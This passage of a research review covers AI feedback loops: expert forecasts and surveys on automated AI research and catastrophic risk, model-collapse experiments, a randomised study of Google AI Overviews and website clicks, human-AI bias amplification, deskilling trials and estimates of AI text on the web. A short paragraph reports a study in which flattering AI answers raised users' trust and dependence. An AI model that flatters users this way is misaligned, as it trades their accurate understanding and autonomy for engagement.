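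The forecasters adjust the results further by judgement. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thinks this is too confident and lowers the figures to 60 and 80 per cent, partly to allow for factors the model leaves out.

### What surveys ask experts

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations about one feedback loop, in which AI builds better AI. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Twenty interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about how soon it would happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth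 than those at leading AI companies.

These figures do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from earlier participants. People who take self-improving AI seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept.

The interviews also covered whether companies would release AI that can do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems for internal use, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on circumstances. Researchers who expected internal use pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Those who expected release argued that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. The research loop and the revenue loop can compete for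 the same chips, even though each loop also supports the other.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated, over three rounds, the probability that each of 24 risks would cause different levels of harm in the next five years. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

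If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers (12.0 to 21.6). The intervals cover uncertainty in the panel's average, so individual answers could differ by much more.

Ratings of separate risks do not show how the risks interact. If the two catastrophes were independent, the probability of at least one would be about 35 per cent. It could be as low as 21.5 per cent if competition caused a catastrophe only when dangerous capabilities did too, or as high as 38 per cent if the two never occurred together. They are unlikely to be independent, since the study describes competition as a risk partly because it leads developers to release unsafe systems. Some experts may therefore have counted the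 same disaster under both headings. To measure the interaction, a survey would have to ask how likely one catastrophe is if the other occurs and if it does not.

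## Experiments that train models on their own output

Several of the models described above assume that AI gets worse when developers train it on earlier AI output. Researchers can test this directly by training a model, using it to generate data, training a second model on those data, and measuring what the second model has lost. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety that can build up over many such rounds.

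### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest generative model is a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Suppose a researcher fits one to n real measurements, draws n new values from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to those values, and so on.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate from n values is, on average, 1 − 1/n times the true variance. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) derives the same factor for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Each round multiplies the expected variance by this factor again, so with n = 100 it falls to 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of the original, after 100 rounds. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each round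 starts from a mean that is slightly wrong.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias from the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, because errors multiply. A 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the variance. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100 per cent. With the biased estimate, the median run keeps only about 13 per cent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

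This kind of collapse happens only if sampling noise does not fade over successive rounds. If the sample size doubled every round, from 100 to 200 to 400 and so on, the expected variance would fall by only about 2 per cent in total, however many rounds followed.

Rare items disappear first. If an item makes up one in a thousand of the data and each round draws 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that a given round misses it. Once a round misses it, later rounds cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare items early collapse. They call the stage at which the output barely resembles the original data late collapse. Two other errors can add to sampling noise. The model may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, or the training method may favour certain solutions.

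Models can also degrade one another. In *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, Gao and Li (2025) analyse a text model and an image model that train on each other's output. They measure the text model's diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn texts differ. With N samples per update, expected diversity can fall by at most 1/N of its current value each time, the same rate as in the bell curve. Training both models pushes the loss of diversity towards that maximum, but adding outside text and images prevents collapse.

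### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (word pieces) and had the model predict the 64 tokens that followed each block. They trained the next generation of the model on these predictions, which formed an artificial dataset the same size as the original.

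The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. For the runs that kept no real data, they report a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The wording is ambiguous, but on either reading the later models still predicted the articles much better than the model did before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each round of training, the loss was minor.

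The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging repetition did not help and doubled perplexity. The team generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the full range of possible ones, so the artificial data favoured typical text from the start.

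Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied this preference for typical output in image generators. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits, starting from scratch in each generation. They tracked the quality and diversity of the generated images and their distance from real images.

Models trained only on generated images produced images that were further from real ones within five generations. Sampling from the model's full range reduced both quality and diversity, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. Sampling mostly typical images preserved quality, but diversity fell faster. A developer who checked only whether individual images looked good could therefore miss the loss of diversity.

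Alemohammad and colleagues then kept the original photographs in every training set. The models deteriorated more slowly, and the team concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays collapse. When each generation had enough new real images, however, performance settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

### Keeping the real data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objected that most earlier studies discarded old data each round, whereas data on the internet accumulate. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new dataset the size of the original. They trained the next model either on this dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

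The table gives the prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) on held-out stories:

| Model | First round, original data | Fourth round, data accumulated | Fourth round, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| the same, sampling mostly likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulated sets are larger, so the team also trained the small GPT-2 on sets of the same size that contained only generated text. The model's error in the fourth round was 2.18, between the other two results. Size therefore explains only part of the difference, and keeping the original stories explains the rest.

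A simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why. When developers replace the data, each round adds the same amount of new error to what it inherits, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times its initial level. When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² of the initial level to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the training set is entirely generated but grows each round, averaging reduces the squared error added in round i to 1/i of the initial level, but there are no original data to limit the errors already made. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

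| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Results for other kinds of model were less uniform. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error of a model that generates molecular structures stayed roughly constant over eight rounds. For an image model trained on faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated faces. They also re-examined the face experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original photographs. They interpreted the error as levelling off, whereas the original team had interpreted its rise as delayed. The curve covers too few generations to show which interpretation is right.

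### Different definitions of collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) examined 28 prominent publications and found at least eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), these include error that grows without limit, variance that shrinks to zero, and a change in how fast performance improves with more data.

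Whether the accumulating straight-line model collapses depends on how collapse is defined. Its error never exceeds about 1.64 times the initial level, so it avoids collapse by the standard of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data. A hundred batches of real data would have reduced the error to less than a hundredth of its initial level, so by this standard the model has collapsed badly. The second comparison is often more useful to a developer because it shows how much improvement was lost by training on generated data.

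### Mixed data without labels

Text collected from the web mixes new human writing with AI output, usually without labels. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case using a bell curve as the model. Each round adds a batch of real values mixed with values generated by the current model, and the next model is fitted to all the accumulated data without distinguishing between the two.

They find that the fitted curve approaches the true one in the long run if a particular sum grows without limit, and that some error remains otherwise. Each round adds one term to the sum: the share of real data in the new batch multiplied by that batch's share of all the data so far. Any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, is enough for the error to disappear eventually.

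A falling share of real data can also prevent collapse if it falls slowly enough. When all batches are the same size, a share that falls in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds falls too fast. If the total amount of data doubles each round, the share can fall faster, in proportion to 1 divided by the number of rounds. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for a broader class of models, even as the real share vanishes. It also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

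Even a process that eventually reaches the truth may do so very slowly. Turgeman and Tirer show that a model learns at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly above that. If the batches are equal in size, ten times as much data eventually divides the squared error by 10 when less than half is generated, by about 3.2 when 75 per cent is, and by only 1.6 when 90 per cent is. Learning slows because the generated data repeat the model's mistakes and there are too few real data to correct them. A diffusion model that they retrained repeatedly on small photographs behaved broadly as the theory predicts.

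Diffusion models have further sources of error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one of them, truncation, is enough to cause a progressive drift from the real data. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), output stayed stable when 90 per cent of the data in each round were new and real.

### Filters and outside checks

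The 50 per cent threshold gives a rough idea of how good a filter must be. If a batch contains 90 AI pages and 10 human ones, a filter that removes 80 per cent of the AI pages and no human ones leaves 18 AI pages and 10 human ones, so most of the batch is still AI-generated. The filter has to remove about 89 per cent of the AI pages to reach an even split, and more if it also removes human pages.

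Developers must do this without knowing which pages are AI-generated. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse describe how it progresses but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. It focuses on rare material because collapse removes that material instead of reducing everything equally. Work cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) found that biased selection of data can speed up collapse. A quality filter that prefers typical text would be biased in this way.

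Some generated data can be checked without relying on another model's judgement. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows, a test shows whether a program works, and the rules of Go determine who has won. The result of each check adds information that the model did not already have, which is why AlphaGo Zero could learn from games against itself without collapsing.

The benefit depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones (invented figures). About 83 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, so they are much better training material than the model's unchecked output.

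Correct data can still become narrow. If easy and hard problems are equally common, and the model solves 90 per cent of the easy ones but only 5 per cent of the hard ones, hard problems supply about one in twenty of the accepted answers, even with a perfect checker. The developer would need 18 times as many attempts at each hard problem to balance the set. Checking is also little help in history, journalism or poetry, where no program can establish whether a new text is good.

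*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigation, in which performance levels off below that of the first model, from prevention, in which later models at least match the first. When the paper appeared, no closed loop was known to achieve prevention without outside knowledge, such as a verifier that selects the data.

### What a fixed budget buys

A developer must also decide whether generating data is the best use of limited money and computing power. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares three ways to add an example to a training set in mathematics or physics: a new real question, another answer to an existing question, or a new question that AI derives from existing ones. New real questions were a better use of the budget than extra answers. The apparent benefit of AI-written questions came only from making the training set larger. When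 the total number of examples was equal, extra answers to the original questions did better.

The TinyStories results support the same conclusion. Using a fifth of the stories, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reached an error of 2.28 after one pass over the real stories and three generated batches, each the same size as the real set. Three passes over the real stories alone reached an error of 1.99 with less training. The gains from accumulation in their main table may therefore come largely from longer training.

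Comparing equal numbers of examples can be unfair to generated data, however, because generated examples are far cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and generated data at equal cost, from $100 to $1,000, with an additional $13,000 budget for 10,000 human examples. At that price, $1,000 buys only about 770 human examples, too few for meaningful training according to the study.

### When AI output helps and when it harms

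*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues found that modest amounts can improve a model. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how much real data the developer has.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of a dataset comes from a model whose mean is wrong by half a standard deviation. This shifts the overall mean by 0.005 standard deviations, however large the dataset is. With 1,000 real values, sampling error is more than six times as large, so the contamination hardly matters. Beyond about 40,000 real values, the contamination causes a larger error than sampling does.

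Training on unchecked model output can help when developers would otherwise lose information from earlier data. In simulations with bell curves, Alemohammad and colleagues trained each generation on new real data and output from the previous model. Moderate amounts of output improved the result because it carried some information from earlier real data that later models never saw. The safe ratio of output to real data fell as the amount of real data grew or as sampling favoured typical output more strongly. Developers who keep all their old data already have this information, so they gain nothing from this effect.

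So generated data do little good or harm if they repeat what a retained dataset already contains and add few new errors. They harm a model when they displace real data, or when their errors are large compared with the errors the real data would leave. They can help a model learn more than its existing data contain when an outside check supplies new information. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows that, in theory, successive networks trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset, although these linear networks are much simpler than a language model.

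### How closely this resembles current training

The early experiments probably exaggerate the loss, because they discarded old data, used a single line of models and included no selection or correction of the output. Developers can keep their earlier data, and their training sets have grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite 1.4 trillion tokens for the first version of Meta's Llama, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Turgeman and Tirer point out that generative models have kept improving dramatically. Any damage has therefore been smaller than the gains from other sources, though it could still be substantial.

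The accumulation experiments may be too reassuring. Their largest language model had 126 million parameters, and their "real" data was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Simple stories contain few of the rare facts that collapse removes first, and losing a fact that appears once in a million sentences would barely change the average error. None of these experiments measures how much the AI text now on the web degrades a leading model.

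Models calibrated on the early results are therefore better treated as pessimistic cases than as forecasts. This applies to the 8 per cent figure in *Generative AI and Data Quality*, which comes from image generators retrained on their own output. Baumann and colleagues cite the early collapse research and assume how strong the effect is, and that assumption can determine whether average welfare rises or falls. In their main illustration, human work is worth 4.5. Average welfare falls by 0.25 if AI work loses 2 of that value when everyone uses AI, but rises by 0.1 if the loss is only 0.4.

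How developers treat old data matters as much. In Bos and Bosi's network model, new material makes up a fixed share of each training set, and errors in one worked example double in about 43 rounds. If developers instead kept all the old data and added equal batches, the share of new material would shrink each round, and doubling would take well over a thousand rounds.

Training still requires new human material even when data accumulates. A model of the training-data loop should therefore track how much people still write, since AI use may reduce that amount while adding more AI-generated text.

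## Experiments with people who use AI

All of the main loops pass through people, who decide whether to visit a website, believe an answer or practise a skill. Researchers can measure these responses by giving randomly chosen people access to AI and comparing them with the rest. The experiments below each measure one link of a loop, or at most two in a row. None runs a whole loop through AI systems in public use, so none shows directly whether a change would grow or fade.

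### Google's AI summaries and visits to websites

In the publisher loop, people who get an answer from AI stop visiting the sites behind it. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested whether this happens with Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on many of its results pages. In January and February 2026, 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

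The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every summary and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the first two groups, more than 95 per cent noticed no change or were unsure, which means that few of them could have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

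Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. The extension also recorded when it had hidden one, which let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kind of search in both groups:

| Average per search | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a summary: clicks to websites | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with a summary: share with no click to a website | 72% | 54% |
| Searches with a summary: clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.02 |
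| Searches without a summary: clicks to websites | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches: clicks to websites | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Where summaries appeared, they reduced clicks to websites by 38 per cent and made searches 33 per cent more likely to end without such a click. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a revision in June changed these figures slightly, to 39.8 and 34.5 per cent. On searches that triggered no summary, the extension changed nothing, and the two groups clicked about equally often.

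Across all searches, clicks fell by about 19 per cent. This figure is a better guide to websites' total loss from this kind of search, because most searches had no summary. Agarwal and Sen expect the total loss to grow as Google shows summaries more often, but it may not grow in proportion. In the revised paper, searches for information lost 0.26 clicks each, while the effects on searches for a particular site or a purchase were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

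Almost the whole effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. Summaries further down made no measurable difference. But Google chooses the position, so searches with a summary at the top may have differed from those with one further down. Only an experiment that randomised the position could show that it caused the difference.

The revised paper found no evidence for Google's argument that the visits websites still receive are of higher quality. People who had seen summaries were just as likely as others to return to the results page and to leave a website within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on websites. Agarwal and Sen report in an article for ProMarket that links inside the summaries drew only about 8 per cent of clicks, so they did little to make up for the lost visits.

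### Advertising and satisfaction

Clicks on advertisements did not measurably change. There were only about two such clicks per hundred searches, so a modest change could have gone undetected, but there is no evidence that summaries reduced Google's advertising income. If they did not, the immediate loss falls on websites, and Google is harmed only if its source material later gets worse.

The number of searches did not clearly change either. The control group averaged 98 searches over two weeks, and people without summaries averaged about 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. This is consistent with no change, or with a rise or fall of 10 per cent.

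At the end of the two weeks, people with and without summaries rated Google almost identically, at about 4 out of 5, on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The AI Mode group rated overall satisfaction more than a point lower, so the survey could detect a large difference. It might have missed a small one, because people were rating two weeks of searches from memory. Agarwal raised this possibility himself in an interview with Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

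People in AI Mode made only 0.36 clicks per search. This figure is only suggestive, because many others in that group removed the extension or found a way round it, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

### What the search experiment can and cannot identify

Random assignment identifies how AI summaries change people's clicks while the rest of the web stays the same. For *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen registered their main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable ones. The final sample was smaller than the planned 1,500 or so people but still ample for an effect of this size. They had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks.

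The experiment can't test the later links in the publisher loop, because no website loses enough visits from a few hundred people to change what it publishes. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studies how AI Overviews affect one source platform, Reddit, but it has to rely on observation instead of random assignment. The experiment also doesn't cover phones, where a summary takes up more of the screen and the effect could differ.

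Long-run habits are also uncertain. After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups, so that people who had seen summaries no longer did. About 60 per cent of participants had kept the extension, and clicks again rose when it hid the summaries, so the effect is more than a brief reaction to a changed page. Over several years, people might learn to scroll past summaries, which would help websites. Google might also move its users towards something like AI Mode, which would probably hurt websites.

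### When people and AI pass biases to each other

Errors can also pass from people to AI and back. In Bos and Bosi's network model, much of the outcome depends on whether AI returns these errors unchanged or amplifies them. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot found that AI can do either (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

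In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on new faces. The network's output was "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

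The network enlarged the bias because the judgements were noisy. Suppose the labels are random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad". The faces then don't help predict the label, so the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time, which is right 53 per cent of the time. A network trained on such labels did this. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points.

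A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. They made each judgement, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused on the judgements people made before seeing the answer. The share of these that were "sad" rose from 49.9 per cent before people worked with the network to an average of 56.3 per cent while they did, an effect size of 0.84 standard deviations.

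For comparison, other groups saw answers from people who had themselves studied the original judgements. Those people answered "sad" 55 per cent of the time, so they passed on a much smaller bias than the network did. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that they came from AI, Glickman and Sharot misled two of the groups about the source:

| Source of the answers | What people were told | "Sad" judgements, first block | Last block |
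|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | a person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| people | people | no clear change | average 51.5% |

Both the answers and the label influenced people. People also changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with AI, compared with 11 per cent of those with a person. In every group, though, people moved towards their source's bias without going beyond it, and the amplification came from training the network.

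An initial bias of 3.1 points grew to 15.3 points in the network, which then raised people's own bias by 6.4 points, about twice the original. If researchers had retrained the network on the new judgements and the same pattern had held, the bias would have grown further. By a rough calculation, the network would have returned a bias of about 3 points with accurate labels. If people had again taken on about 40 per cent of that, they would have ended up with little more than 1 point, and the bias would have faded.

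Glickman and Sharot ran only one round, so their experiment covers two links of the chain, from people to AI and from AI to other people. Their network learned only from one group's quick judgements, whereas developers of public systems use many kinds of data.

### Accurate and biased advice

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure, a second overstated it by about 25 points, and a third gave correct figures with random errors added. After 30 trials with each, the biased algorithm had increased the bias in people's own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points (effect size 0.28). The accurate one had reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (effect size 0.32).

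Longer exposure had larger effects. In follow-up studies with 50 people each, the biased algorithm produced a bias of 5.0 points (effect size 0.72), and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points (effect size 0.64). AI can therefore make its users more accurate as well as more biased.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equally large effects. This matters for models in which checking keeps errors down, because people are less likely to check an influence they have not noticed.

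The final experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public AI image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. They then asked 100 people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. After briefly seeing the generated images, people chose the white man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28 to 27 per cent. The effect size for the difference between the groups was 0.46.

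This experiment measures only how AI images affect human judgement, since nobody trained an image generator on the participants' choices. Participants answered soon after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted.

### Later experiments on biases and groups

Glickman and Sharot repeated the image experiment with slight changes and obtained a similar result. Later work has mostly tested related effects under different conditions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased AI system matched its racial preferences almost exactly. This response was much stronger than in the dot experiment, but people made the hiring decisions with the AI's help and could match its preferences just by following its advice. Glickman and Sharot measured judgements that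 people made before they saw the AI's answer, which tests whether people had adopted the bias themselves.

Experiments with groups that mix people and AI are more encouraging. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Shiiku and colleagues, in which networks of people, AI systems or both revised stories. Variety fell in the AI-only networks, while mixed networks kept a better balance between creativity and variety. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. These studies measure how ideas spread within a group and do not retrain the AI on what the group produces, but they suggest that results from one person and one AI system may not hold in a larger network.

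AI output can also affect how much people use AI. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering answers increased users' trust in AI and dependence on it, and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. In many modelled loops, better AI attracts more use, but this finding suggests that use can also rise when answers are pleasing but unhelpful.

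### What people can do after the AI is gone

The first link in the human-knowledge loop runs from AI use to reduced learning. To test this link, researchers need to measure what people can do after they lose access to AI, because good results with AI may reflect the system's ability rather than the person's.

The best-known trial, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), involved about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than a control group during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. The trial also included a scaffolded tutor, which supported students through a problem but left them work to do. This version largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The effect on learning can therefore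 depend on how much of the work the AI does.

Harm can appear after very little use of AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The AI group lost the assistant after 12 problems, and both groups then got the same last few problems. The AI group performed worse on these and gave up more readily. Liu and colleagues found similar effects in two further experiments, which included reading tasks.

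Models of reduced learning usually assume that people make less effort while AI is available, but here the loss of persistence continued after the AI was removed. The test came straight after the practice, though, so it may partly measure annoyance at losing a useful tool. A test some weeks later would better separate annoyance from lost skill.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that, in a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers with AI access gained less mastery of an unfamiliar programming library than those without it. The effect seemed to depend on how they used the AI, but participants chose this themselves, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

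### Trials that found no clear loss

Several experiments found no clear harm to unaided performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people did a task with AI help and 100 did it without. The score was the number of discs a person held at the end, out of 64. People with AI averaged 27.3 and the others 21.5. In later rounds without AI, the people who had practised with it did not do reliably better or clearly worse than the control group.

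Among people with AI help, those who scored higher with it tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). This could mean that relying on AI reduces learning, or that weaker players relied on it more. The same two explanations fit the results of a logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomised the cost of help, but people chose whether to ask for it, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to do so.

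*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested three ways of learning with a language model. Access to the model alone did not significantly change performance on a later test without AI, but the test had only six questions, so a small loss would have been hard to detect. Learners who also received metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to reflect on how they are learning, left fewer answers to the AI and did better on the test. Adding a reward for effort instead had no significant effect on either measure, so encouraging effort may not be enough to protect learning.

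The mixed results show that AI use can damage skills, though not that it always does, and that design can reduce the damage. It is therefore unsafe to use one fixed figure for lost learning in a model of the human-knowledge loop. The model would need at least two kinds of use, one in which AI replaces practice and one in which it supports practice, and an estimate of how common each is.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examines millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, a setting closer to ordinary use than the trials. It finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Students were not assigned to use AI, so the study compares problems that AI could solve easily with those it could solve less easily, and work done under more supervision with work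 done under less. It covers a much longer period than the trials, but provides weaker evidence that AI caused the changes.

All of this evidence concerns individual skill, and it does not show whether people who learn less go on to write or share less, which would affect the material available for later AI systems. The trials are also too short to show whether those who lose skill then use AI more, as the model by Frigerio and colleagues assumes. The logic-puzzle study points to a more immediate problem for schools and employers, which could miss a loss of skill if they measured only work done with AI. In that study, people's puzzle-solving speed with AI overstated their later unaided speed by 0.22 items a minute, while people who had worked alone later did slightly better than their earlier speed suggested.

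## Measurements of AI text and human writing on the web

The strength of the training-data loop depends partly on how much AI text the web contains and how much people still write, and researchers have begun to measure both. Nearly all published figures for the "share of AI text" refer to the pages people publish, rather than the pages they read or the text developers use for training.

### What each estimate counts

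Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), uses data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the public web about once a month. The team took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a free AI detector.

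In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new English-language websites, which the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, used an even narrower sample in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, testing 55,400 English articles with publication dates from January 2020 to March 2026.

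The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl archives and corrected the results for detector errors.

| Study | What it counts | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% |
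| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | about 35% |
| Graphite | new English articles, early 2026 | average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |

Most of the difference between 10 and 35 per cent comes from old pages. A crawl captures the stock of pages online at one time, many of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The other estimates for new sites and articles describe the flow into that stock.

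The 35 per cent figure from Bestvater and colleagues is weakened by the small share of pages that carry a publication date, only 10 to 15 per cent of each crawl. Suppose the detector flags 35 per cent of all pages published since ChatGPT's release and 1 per cent of older ones. The overall rate would then be 10 per cent only if about 26 per cent of pages were new. If more pages than that are new, undated new pages must contain less AI text than dated new ones. Pew Research Center itself warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

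The agreement with Dolezal and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They sampled one page per site, so a site with ten thousand AI-generated pages counted the same as one with ten. The date the Internet Archive first saved a page can also be later than its publication date.

Graphite reports the highest figure even though it counts an article only if AI wrote most of it, whereas the other studies also count AI-edited text. This is probably because Graphite included only pages whose code marks them as articles. Such pages include articles written to attract search traffic, which cost much less to generate with AI than to commission from a writer.

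### Has the growth stopped?

According to Graphite, AI's share of new articles reached 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years, and has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. An earlier version of Graphite's study, which used a different detector, showed the same plateau. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) contrasts that result with a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

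Across all pages, however, Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth in AI's share sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

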